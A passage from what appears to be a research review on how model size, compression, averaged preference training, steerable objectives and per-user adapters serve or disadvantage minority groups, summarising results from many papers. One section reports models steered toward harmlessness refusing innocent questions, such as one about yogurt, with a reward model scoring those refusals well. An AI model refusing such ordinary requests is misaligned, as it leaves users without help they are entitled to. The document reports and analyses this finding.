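The researchers also trained the models further on about 800,000 comparisons from other sources. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters then raised accuracy on difficult knowledge questions from 70.3% to 79.3%. Accuracy at predicting users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, rose only from 66.8% to 68.9%. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy on these comparisons, but it is well below 100% if people often disagree about the same pair of answers.

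WorldPM also contains an example of scale helping a minority. In most StackExchange pairs, voters preferred the longer answer. Very early in training, a model picked the right answer in 82% of the pairs where the longer one had won, but in only 57% of those where the shorter one had won. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same on the others. Larger models also relied less on length. In these pairs the text can show why voters preferred the shorter answer, so a larger model with more training can learn the exceptions and still recognize that longer answers usually win. It can't resolve a disagreement between two readers of the same pair in this way.

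### Taking parameters away

Developers often compress a trained model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes parameters, usually by setting the least important ones to zero, and quantization stores each parameter with fewer digits. Both produce a model that only approximates the original, so researchers can use them to test what happens when capacity falls.

The theory of limited capacity predicts that small groups lose first while the average changes little, as in the three-group example.

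*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) reports a milder version of this pattern in image models that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate of wrongly labelling people as blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for everyone else. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, cites these figures as evidence that pruning raises errors for underrepresented groups.

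The percentages are relative to very different starting points, however. The false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men, an increase of 0.46 percentage points, and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women, an increase of 0.26 points. Men still had a lower rate than women after pruning. The largest change was among older men, whose rate rose from 1.1% to 2.3%.

The same survey reports that quantization affected different classes much less than pruning did. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) examined why pruning harms some classes more than others. After controlling for the type of model, the dataset and the pruning method, it found that accuracy fell more for classes with few training examples and for complex ones. A group with plenty of data can therefore also lose accuracy early if its task is harder. This fits the linear theory, in which the strength of a group's need matters as well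 as its share.

The damage also depends on how developers prune. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) finds that removing up to 90% of a model's parameters may add no bias if developers choose which ones to remove across the whole network and then train it further. A network that can lose that many parameters this way had a lot of spare capacity for its task.

The evidence for language models is mixed. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) tested four multilingual models of 8 to 103 billion parameters in up to 23 languages. Quantization tended to do more harm to languages with less training data and, on average, to those not written in the Latin alphabet, though it occasionally improved results. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) found no such disproportionate harm from one widely used kind of quantization.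 Both may be right, since a method that discards little precision may leave no group with a noticeable loss.

More recent work on social bias finds that the group most affected by compression varies with the model and the test. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measures how often compressed models prefer a stereotyped statement. One method that stores parameters in 3 bits raised this preference by about 6 percentage points for statements about men and lowered it by about 4 for statements about women, so the overall change was close to zero. One pruning method raised it by about 7 points for men and lowered it by about 9 for women.

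Compression methods often discard details of a finished model by a rule unrelated to users, such as the size of each parameter. Unless further training follows, compression does not divide the remaining capacity again by minimizing the average loss. It therefore may not simply take capacity from the users who had the least weight in training, and a small model trained from scratch could favour different groups from a large model compressed to the same size.

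### More users and more standards

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that scale creates a problem of its own. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a measure of performance improves as developers add data, parameters or compute. Diaz and Madaio do not dispute that the measures improve. They doubt that a single measure can represent quality for everyone as the data and the population of users grow. Their argument has four steps:

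1. A measure of performance reflects the people whose data went into the test, and the sampling method determines who they are.
2. As the test data grows, it includes more subgroups of people.
3. Subgroups can have incompatible ideas of what a good output is.
4. The risk that a single measure conflicts with some subgroup's idea therefore grows with the data.

Probability supports the second step. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people includes at least one member about 10% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 almost always does. Real data isn't a random sample, because people who adopt a new service early differ from those who join later. Diaz and Madaio still expect the number of subgroups to grow, but more slowly and in an order that depends on how developers collect the data.

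For the third step, they cite surveys showing that values differ between and within countries. They also cite an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Their choices varied considerably between cultures. Research on fairness in India found that caste and religion matter there in ways that measures designed in Western countries miss.

A shared measure can also be wrong for one of the groups. Suppose a developer scores every answer by how direct it is, and a larger model is more direct. The score rises both for users who prefer blunt answers and for users who prefer gentle ones, even though the second group now likes the answers less. Reporting the score separately for each group would not reveal this harm.

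Diaz and Madaio's argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on models of different sizes. It also concerns the amount of data and the number of people involved, and a network can grow without serving more people. They present the argument as an extension of the curse of multilinguality. The 200-language experiment suggests that added capacity can remove most of that curse, but no amount of capacity settles a conflict between standards, so the comparison with languages may understate how hard the problem is.

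New subgroups, however, need not bring new conflicts. Many will want much the same things as existing users, and others will reveal what they need by what they ask. The amount of unresolved disagreement they add is what matters. WorldPM comes closest to testing this. In that study, a model trained on one community's votes did not keep improving by other raters' standards.

### What size removes, by cause

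When sharing parameters hurts performance because the model is too small, enlarging it enough can remove the loss. The size needed depends on the number of languages or user needs the model serves and on the amount of training text. Developers often train larger models on more text and for more purposes, so a model ten times as large may not have ten times as much capacity to spare for any one group.

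The pair of community tasks suggests that different groups' updates can still conflict after the model has enough capacity. The remedies mainly involve changing how training combines or separates those updates.

Enlarging a model doesn't give it more text to learn from, but it can still help with languages that have little text. Dag and colleagues also trained a much larger model, with 21 billion stored parameters, on 200 languages. For 137 of them, training went through all the available text more than four times, and each repetition adds less than the one before. In the main experiments, going from 1 to 32 experts in the 200-language models lowered the loss by 0.218 for languages with little text and by 0.196 for those with a lot. More capacity seems to help a model use what it has learned from other languages, even when it can't learn much more from a language's own text.

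In the 70/30 split without labels, unresolved disagreement keeps the average loss at 0.61 or higher, however large the model is. But a larger model may detect clues that a smaller one misses, such as how the user phrases the request. Suppose a clue in the message points to the right group for 90% of the users in each group. A model that uses it perfectly can lower the average loss to about 0.29, and by always giving the likelier reply it can satisfy 90% of users instead of 70%. Reducing the loss further would require more information about the user.

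## Experiments that train one model on conflicting preferences

In ordinary preference training, the model's only information about a user comes from the prompt. Several experiments measure how much this disadvantages a group whose tastes differ from the majority's. Others state in the input which trade-off the user wants. This resolves the disagreement, but the model is still trained more on some trade-offs than others, and the developer chooses which.

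### One reward for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on what a group loses when the model doesn't know whom it is serving. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.) They assume that raters belong to groups and that a single reward model learns from all of them without knowing who is who. For any pair of responses, its best prediction is then the average of the groups' preferences, each weighted by its data share. The language model trained on this reward falls short of one trained for group u alone. Measured by group u's own reward,

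shortfall of group u ≥ C × ε × (1 − data share of group u)

Here ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups, it is the distance between their preferences. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other prefer the first of two responses, the distance for that pair of responses is 0.6. C combines several constants and is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker.

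With shares of 80% and 20%, the guaranteed shortfall is four times as large for the minority as for the majority. Shrinking the minority further adds little to its guaranteed shortfall, since the last factor in the bound rises only from 0.8 to 0.99 as the share falls from 20% to 1%. For a small group, the bound depends mostly on how unusual its tastes are. With more than two groups, the bound covers a group only if its preferences are the furthest from those of some other group.

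Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, to simulate comparisons from two groups of users. They trained single reward models on these comparisons, varying how many users came from each group. The table's last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, weighted by group size |
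|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the minority made up a third of the users, the reward model was already less accurate for them than random guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A developer who tested the reward model on users in the same proportions as the training data would see almost no difference between the first and last rows.

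If both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37% of them. A single score can match only one group's preference when the two disagree about a pair, so if they had disagreed about every pair, the two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. In the even split they add up to 137%.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from their combined comparisons to write very positive reviews and ignored length. Another training method, also without information about the reader, produced reviews that were both positive and short, which means much of the minority's loss was avoidable.

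### Training for the group with the lowest reward

That other method, which gives the paper its name, has three steps:

1. Sort the raters into groups. Assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. During reinforcement learning, compute the average reward of each group under the current language model.
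3. Update the language model to raise the reward of the group that currently has the lowest, then return to step 2.

Group-robust objectives apply a similar idea to ordinary training by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. With a single reward model trained on ten majority users for every minority user, the minority's win rate was 45% to 46% in all three pairs, so training made the model worse for them. With the new method it was 56% to 60%. The majority's win rate was also 0.5 to 2.4 points higher. That difference is small, since one answer moves the rate by 2 points with only 50 test prompts, but there was no sign that the minority's gain made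 the model worse for the majority.

The method needs a good reward model for every group, but a small group supplies little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. They propose reward models that share a layer trained on every group's comparisons, with a small separate part for each group. The simple networks that Wu and colleagues analysed have a shared block with the same layout. In theory, the errors in a group's reward model then shrink with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's own part of it.

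The experiment used school mathematics problems and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The majority mostly wanted brief answers, and the minority wanted explanations that lead the reader through each step. Both cared somewhat about correctness. The table gives the minority's average score, which was 0.415 when the model was trained on the minority's true reward.

| Minority's data share | Separate reward models | Shared layer |
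|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing parameters helps the minority while it has little data and hurts it once it has more. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern for French and Russian when they cut the corpora for those languages. The turning point is approximate because the scores for separate reward models fluctuate. On film reviews, the shared layer helped at every minority share from 1% to 20%. The minority there also wanted some of the brevity that the majority wanted, so the majority's data was more useful to it.

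*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also concludes that training on a single averaged reward systematically disadvantages minority groups. Its experiments use controlled preference data and a fixed way of sorting people into groups, and change only how the reward model learns. This design isolates the effect of averaging but doesn't establish how large that effect is in a deployed assistant.

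### Stating the trade-off in the input

The alternative is to tell the model what the user wants. Researchers usually describe this as a choice among objectives, such as being helpful, harmless or funny, each with its own reward model. A user's preference is then a list of fractions that add up to one, called a preference vector. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a preference vector w from a distribution p.
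2. Give w to the model. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for example, write it at the start of the prompt: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."
3. Let the model answer, and score the answer with each objective's reward model.
4. Multiply each score by its fraction in w, add the results, and adjust the parameters to raise the sum.

Over many rounds, training maximizes

average, over w drawn from p, of (w₁ × reward 1 + w₂ × reward 2 + …)

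This formula has two kinds of weight. The fractions in w set how much each objective counts for one user, who can choose them. The distribution p sets how much each kind of user counts in training, and the developer chooses it before anyone uses the model.

Methods differ in how they supply w and in how they choose p. Lee and colleagues compare several of them:

| Method | Where the preference enters | Which preferences it trains on |
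|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt, as a target score for each objective | Whatever the relabelled training data contains |
| Panacea | Parameters, as scaling factors in every layer of an adapter | All equally, with extra draws that count only one objective |
| Conditional Language Policy | Parameters, as a mixture of several copies | All equally |
| MO-ODPO | Prompt, as text | A spread that the developer tunes for each task |

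Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning, the method from *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, is a simpler case that trains the model on only two opposing preferences. The weights on their losses take the place of p.

Some methods let users state how much of each quality they want. In *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025), the prompt names one to three qualities, chosen at random during training from helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, with a level for each. A single reward model classifies how much of each quality an answer has. With the coarsest levels, it identified the level correctly 92% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 96% at 72 billion. With the finest levels, its accuracy was only 29% and 38%. Extra parameters helped more with the finest levels, but a user who asks for such a level is still relying on a reward model that usually misjudged those levels.

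Researchers disagree about whether one network can handle all preferences. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a network shared by every preference performs poorly when objectives conflict. They train a second network that takes w as its input and outputs parameters for the main one, then blend these with a shared set, so each preference gets partly different parameters without separate training. On simulated robots and a navigation game, this did better than earlier methods, including single networks that take w as an ordinary input. But Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, trained a single network that takes w as an ordinary input, using a different objective, and it had the best average rank among recent methods on eight control tasks.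 The training objective, rather than sharing itself, may therefore explain some of the poor performance of shared networks. Neither study used language models.

### The training draws as weights on users

Lee and colleagues prove that if one model can come within a small margin of the best possible reward for every stated preference, it is within the same margin of the best achievable average for any p. Similarly, in the 70/30 example with labels, the data shares don't affect the best solution because every group can get what it wants.

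If the model can't match the separate optimum for every preference, training can sacrifice preferences that p rarely draws. Suppose 90% of draws are preferences for mostly helpful answers and 10% are for mostly humorous ones. If a parameter change raises the reward by 1 for the helpful draws and lowers it by 1 for the humorous ones, the average reward rises by 0.8, so training makes the change. It would do so even if half of the model's later users wanted humour, because these percentages are shares of training draws and don't have to match the shares of users.

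Developers often draw preferences from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of fractions that add up to one. A number called the concentration controls how the draws spread out. With two objectives, its effect is easy to calculate:

| Concentration | Draws that put at least 90% on one objective | Draws that put 40% to 60% on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
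| 1 (all equally likely) | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

Each figure in the middle column combines both extremes, so half of it applies to each objective. A preference for almost pure humour therefore gets about a fifth of the training under one setting and almost none under another.

Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of model with all three concentration settings. A concentration of 5 was the best setting for harmless versus helpful answers but the worst for humorous versus helpful answers, where the front collapsed and very different requests led to similar outcomes. A concentration of 0.5 restored a spread of outcomes, although in a fuller comparison none of the three settings covered every kind of request well.

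The conflict between humour and helpfulness was more sensitive to the choice of p, even though it was milder than the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. The humour and helpfulness reward models agreed on which of two answers was better 36% to 38% of the time, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. In the MO-ODPO experiments, the best concentration was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

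The draws matter even more if the model doesn't learn to use the stated preference. Lee and colleagues show that if the model ignores w completely, the optimum is the same as if every user had the average preference under p. A symmetric p over two objectives then gives every user a 50/50 compromise. Each objective also has half the weight, relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, that it would have in a model trained for that objective alone. Results improved when the researchers weakened the penalty to compensate, but those runs also had more freedom to move away from the starting model in another way.

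Models can come close to this extreme in practice. Lee and colleagues could not get a spread of outcomes from MO-ODPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, even after several passes through the data. The method's developers had succeeded with a larger model and adjusted all of its parameters. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method failed because it only compares pairs of the model's own answers. If the starting model's answers barely vary along an objective, the stated preference seldom changes which answer wins.

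### Letting the training find the badly served

Lee and colleagues propose a method, MAESTRO, that adjusts p during training. It starts with all preferences equally likely and then repeats:

1. Draw eight preferences from the current p, let the model answer a prompt under each, and score the answers.
2. Shift p toward preferences with low scores. Each objective's score is first converted to roughly its rank within the batch, so that an objective whose rewards are large numbers doesn't dominate.
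3. Draw 64 preferences from the new p and train the model on them as before.

If the model were trained only on the preference it serves worst, the training target would change abruptly whenever a different preference became the worst served. Training on a distribution over preferences, with limits on how concentrated it can become, spreads the training across neighbouring preferences.

All the methods in the main comparison started from Llama 2. The table gives the lowest weighted reward, averaged over five runs, that any tested preference received on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts mostly about harmful subjects. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups merge the parameters of separately trained models.

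| Method | Lowest reward, harmless versus helpful | Lowest reward, humorous versus helpful | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | −0.05 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | 9.0 |

The training times are for harmless versus helpful answers. Training a separate model for each of eleven preferences took 101.9 GPU hours. In the plotted results, MAESTRO matched or exceeded those models. By the definition of binding capacity, this suggests that 7 billion parameters had room for these two conflicts. The comparisons with Panacea and Bone Soups have weaknesses, because the researchers had no runnable code for Panacea and wrote their own version, and they left out one step of Bone Soups.

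MAESTRO's advantage disappeared when the objectives hardly conflicted. In a summarization task, one reward model scored the quality of a summary and another its faithfulness to the original post. They agreed about 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were unrelated. Bone Soups had a better lowest reward than MAESTRO on this task, and Panacea had a better average. With a different reward model for summary quality, one answer suited nearly every preference, so changing p could not help much. MAESTRO gave almost identical answers whatever the stated preference, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

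Adjusting p in this way also gives some users more weight than others. A preference can get many draws because its reward is low, even if few people hold it. Low reward also need not mean that sharing a model causes a large loss. A user who wants equal amounts of two conflicting qualities may get a low score from any model, including one trained for that user alone. MAESTRO would still shift training toward that user, perhaps away from someone with a higher score whom a separate model could serve much better.

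### Mixing policies instead of rewards

All of these language-model methods turn the user's preference into a weighted sum or average of rewards. Kubo and colleagues point out that such sums favour extreme outcomes, and a small change in the weights can make the outcome jump, as it did when three groups competed for two units of capacity. For example, if a model can give a user all of objective 1, all of objective 2, or any random mixture of the two, a user who puts 51% of the weight on objective 1 and 49% on objective 2 gets none of objective 2.

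Kubo and colleagues instead use a smoothed version of an older rule, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome. In the example, if the ideal is a full amount of both objectives, the unsmoothed rule gives the 51/49 user a 51/49 mixture. They prove that when there are finitely many situations and actions and every objective has some weight, their smoothed rule gives each preference exactly one best outcome, which is on the Pareto front and changes gradually with the preference. In language models, the penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the jump less abrupt.

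Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object to weighted sums for a different reason. (A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, in this case a way of answering.) If training merges all the rewards into one number before each update, conflicting preferences compete within the same update, and the result may serve each of them worse than it could. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and a further one that imitates bad answers, meaning answers that fail on any of the rewards. All the policies use the same language model, and each has its own short learned prefix. To produce a token, the model computes scores for every possible next token under each prefix and combines them:

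final score = α₁ × score under prefix 1 + α₂ × score under prefix 2 + … − γ × score under the bad-answer prefix

The user or developer sets α and γ when the model runs, so changing the trade-off needs no further training. In theory, if the α's add up to 1 + γ and each policy is trained to its optimum, the result is the same as training directly for that trade-off with an extra penalty for answers that fail on any reward.

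The PRISM paper tests its method on science questions with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The overall score averages correctness, format and both together across two sets of questions. PRISM scored higher than the best method that merges rewards, by 17.8 points on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-3B. The paper also reports a lead of 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but PRISM's listed average on the harder set is 58.45, while its three component scores average 47.6. Using 47.6 instead reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

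Within the Qwen family, the benefit shrank as the model grew. This is consistent with smaller models having more interference, but two models are too few to establish a trend. An answer can be both correct and in the right format, so this experiment tests conflicting updates more than conflicting preferences. The researchers also report that PRISM ranked first among reinforcement-learning methods in tests of helpfulness and safety, where the objectives conflict more directly.

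The policies in PRISM can still interfere with each other, because the updates for each reward change the shared parameters as well as that reward's prefix. An update for safety can therefore worsen the policy for helpfulness. The only exception is the bad-answer policy, whose training changes only its prefix. PRISM also needs more computation for every user, since a model with two rewards processes each token three times, although the three passes can run in parallel.

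### Side effects of steering

Asking a model for more of one quality can change other aspects of its answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. A model told to be entirely helpful lists deer, ducks and other game, while one told to be entirely harmless refuses to answer. When told to weight the two equally, the model gives a similar list and adds advice about licences and local laws.

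At the extreme setting of 100% harmlessness, helpfulness has zero weight in the reward, so a refusal scores as well as an equally harmless answer that also helps. MOSLIM has the same weakness because its reward ignores any quality the prompt doesn't mention. If a prompt asks only for honesty, for example, training doesn't reward helpfulness under that instruction. Users may expect an unmentioned quality to stay the same.

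Part of the problem is that a reward model only approximates the quality the user named. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of ordinary and harmful requests, models steered strongly toward harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different one penalized them. By the second model's scores, users who asked for more harmlessness got less of it, along with less help. All the methods that Lee and colleagues compared had this problem on HH-RLHF, but not on BeaverTails, where most prompts are harmful and a refusal is usually right.

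Humour had a similar problem. Its reward came from a classifier that favours short, casual replies over long explanations, so asking for more humour also meant asking for shorter answers. Rewards-in-Context depended most on particular reward models because it trains directly on their scores. When other reward models judged the same answers, it fell well behind the reinforcement-learning methods, while MAESTRO kept its lead.

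Steering toward one quality can also reduce accuracy. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training the 3-billion-parameter model on the summed rewards raised the share of answers in the right format on the harder science questions from 48% to 88%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 33.9% to 29.9%. With PRISM, the share of correct answers fell to 31.9%. The smaller Qwen model became slightly more accurate under the same training, so accuracy doesn't always fall.

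Lee and colleagues measured only the qualities they were steering. If training for humour and helpfulness also made the model worse at arithmetic or Swahili, their scores would not show it.

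## Experiments that give users or groups their own parameters

When users share a model, updates for one user can change another's answers, even if the model is told what each user wants. Developers can prevent this by giving each user or group some parameters that only its own data changes. A separate model for each user would cost too much, so researchers usually keep most of the model shared and separate only a small part.

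Giving each group its own parameters protects it from other groups' updates. It also gives the model information about which group it is serving, because the software has to know whose parameters to load. Either effect could improve results. Comparing separate parameters with a shared model that gets the same information in its prompt helps separate the two effects.

### What an adapter costs to store

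In LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, two thin tables, A and B, supplement a large fixed one:

output = W · x + B · (A · x)

W is one of the shared model's tables of parameters, and x is its input, a list of numbers. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, A reduces x to 8 numbers and B expands them back to 4,096, so the adapter's contribution at that point depends on x only through those 8 numbers.

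For a model with 32 layers and two adapted tables in each, the storage works out as follows:

- A and B hold 8 × 4,096 parameters each, or 65,536 together, compared with 16.8 million in W.
- With 64 adapted tables, one adapter has about 4.2 million parameters.
- At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 8.4 megabytes.
- Adapters for a million users take up 8.4 terabytes.

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at the same precision, so a million complete copies would need about 1,700 times as much space as the adapters. Storing the adapters is a fairly small obstacle. Training them costs more, and some users have too little data to train one.

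### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested the simplest design, One PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) Per User. They first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on other people's data for tasks such as tagging films, predicting product ratings and writing headlines. Then they froze the model and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each test user on that user's own history. Two people can want different tags for the same film, so these tasks involve unresolved disagreement. Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-U*, built a benchmark around such disagreements.

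The researchers also tried putting a relevant item from the user's history in the prompt, with and without the adapter.

| What the model had | Film tags, accuracy | Product ratings, average error | Headlines, word overlap with the user's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 47.8% | 0.223 | 0.186 |
| One past item in the prompt | 58.7% | 0.214 | 0.191 |
| Personal adapter | 60.0% | 0.179 | 0.191 |
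| Both | 62.6% | 0.196 | 0.194 |

For film tags, adding a single past item to the prompt gave most of the improvement that the adapter gave. The shared model had mainly lacked information about the user, which it could use once given. For product ratings, one past item barely helped, while the adapter cut the error by a fifth. A person's rating habits may show only over many ratings, and an adapter can be trained on more of them than a short prompt can hold. Averaged over all seven tasks, adding personal adapters to a model that already retrieved past items improved results by about 2.5%.

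For each task, the main test used the 100 people with the longest histories, which averaged between 56 and 960 items across tasks. A separate check on film tags and rewritten tweets used 20 users from each level of activity. Adapters helped at every level, but when they were combined with retrieval, their advantage grew with the length of the history.

All these users still share the frozen model. If it handles Swahili poorly, an adapter trained on one person's messages can't fix that, so the Swahili writers would keep most of their disadvantage. An adapter can change the style of an answer much more easily than it can add knowledge missing from pretraining.

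Training each user's adapter separately also repeats work. The cosine similarity between different users' adapters was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, so they had much in common, though some of that probably came from the shared task. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes PER-PCS, a method that uses such overlap to assemble a new user's adapter from pieces of other users' adapters, without further training.

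### Generating an adapter from a description

Training one adapter took about 20 seconds in the experiments of Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*. For the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported, that would be about 324 years of machine time, and the developer would have to repeat it as people's preferences changed. The researchers instead trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another network. Their method, Profile-to-PEFT, works like this:

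1. The base model summarizes the user's history, and the software adds a few past items relevant to the request.
2. A frozen text encoder turns this profile into a list of numbers.
3. The hypernetwork receives the list, along with a marker for one position in the model, and produces A and B for that position. It does this for every adapted table.
4. During training, the software attaches the generated adapter, measures the loss on the user's later texts, and adjusts the hypernetwork to lower it.

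The trained hypernetwork needs 0.57 seconds per user. Training it took about seven and a half hours, and the researchers calculate that the time saved per user makes up for this after 1,450 users.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-8 adapters and tested it on two sets of people who were not in the training data. One set was random, and the other was picked from small, isolated groups of users with similar profiles.

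| Method | Accuracy, random users | Accuracy, unusual users | Time per request, random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 50.5% | 53.2% | 32 ms |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 462 ms |
| Adapter trained on the user's history | 56.8% | 52.8% | 36 ms |
| Generated adapter | 58.0% | 58.1% | 40 ms |

The accuracies are averages over three classification tasks. A long prompt did almost as well as a generated adapter, which again suggests that knowing the user matters more than having separate parameters. But a request with the long prompt took about 14 times as long to process as one without personalization. Users also share the developer's machines, so on a fixed serving budget, long prompts for some users leave less computing for others.

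For the unusual users, an adapter trained on their own history did slightly worse than no personalization, while a generated adapter gained about 5 points. The hypernetwork had learned from other people how a profile relates to what its owner wants, which is positive transfer. On product ratings, however, the unusual users' own adapters did better, with an average error of 0.198, compared with 0.258 for generated ones and 0.465 without personalization.

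Users can still interfere with one another through the hypernetwork, because they all share it and kinds of users who rarely appear in its training data have little influence on it. When the researchers increased the number of user clusters in the training data from 10 to 50, a classification score for unusual users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Adding more users of the same kinds changed little. To serve unusual users well, a developer would therefore do better to recruit a wider variety of people than to recruit more people of the same kinds.

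Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, designed a hypernetwork to run on a phone. It uses the phone's own language model to read a user's past texts and condenses them into a short list of coefficients, which blend a learned set of standard adapters into one for that user. The researchers tested models with 1 and 2 billion parameters on writing product reviews, Reddit posts and titles of scholarly articles. In nearly every test on reviews and posts, more than three quarters of users got text closer to their own writing than a single shared adapter produced. The average also improved, but the remaining users did not benefit. Titles were hard to personalize with any method.

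The ranking also depended on the measure of success. Putting a user's examples in the prompt gave the lowest training loss, but it did worst when the researchers compared the finished text with what the user had written.

Augenstein and colleagues expect their method to underserve an "iconoclastic" user, whose traits don't resemble a blend of the training users' traits, and think that only training on that person's own data would help much. The Profile-to-PEFT results seem to contradict this, since generated adapters did better than individually trained ones for unusual users. But those users did the same tasks as everyone else, and a group average can fail to show how well a method works for someone who resembles nobody in the training data. The product rating results fit the prediction better, perhaps because a profile describes people's rating habits poorly.

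### A shared reward model with a few personal numbers

Preference training needs a reward model for each user or group, and the personal part can be much smaller than an adapter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, assume that everyone's taste is a mixture of a few prototypes. In one version of the model,

score of a response for user i = response · (w₁ × taste 1 + w₂ × taste 2)

Shared networks compute a list of numbers for the response and for each of the two tastes, and the tastes can depend on the prompt. Only w₁ and w₂ are specific to the user. They are fractions that add up to one, so with two prototypes a single number describes a user. A user who is 70% blunt and 30% gentle would have w₁ = 0.7 and w₂ = 0.3.

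The researchers tested this method on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled so that a majority of users always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. They compared the method with ordinary DPO, which does not distinguish between users, and with a version of DPO that learns something about each training user.

| Method | Accuracy, users in the training data | Accuracy, new users |
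|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| DPO with a part for each user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The large version used about 6.3 billion fewer parameters than the personalized DPO model. It located each new user from 10 comparisons, whereas the personalized DPO method treats all new users alike, so the large gap in the last column partly reflects extra information, although 10 comparisons are very few. In theory, the number of comparisons each person must supply grows with the number of prototypes rather than the length of the lists, provided that the shared part has already been learned from many other people's comparisons. The proof covers a linear version of the model.

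A preference for long or short summaries is an easy case because one number describes it. On a real dataset of choices between generated pictures, a version with 6.3 million trained parameters on top of a frozen image model reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, an earlier reward model that trained 986 million. But Chen and colleagues report that one prototype was enough to beat the earlier models, so the gain didn't come from personalization. They suspect that strict instructions to the raters had removed most of the disagreement. After they added red and blue tints to some pictures and gave two groups opposite colour preferences, accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a model that scored pictures the same way for everybody.

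The model fits users poorly when their preferences are not a mixture of the prototypes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if the only prototypes are for blunt and gentle feedback, the model can't represent a user who wants no feedback, however many comparisons that user supplies.

PAL also scores answers without writing them. A developer could have the shared language model write several answers to each request and pick the one with the highest personal score, but this multiplies the computing per request. The developer could instead train a language model on the personal scores, but if users share that model, their preferences can interfere with one another again.

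### What personalization does to general ability

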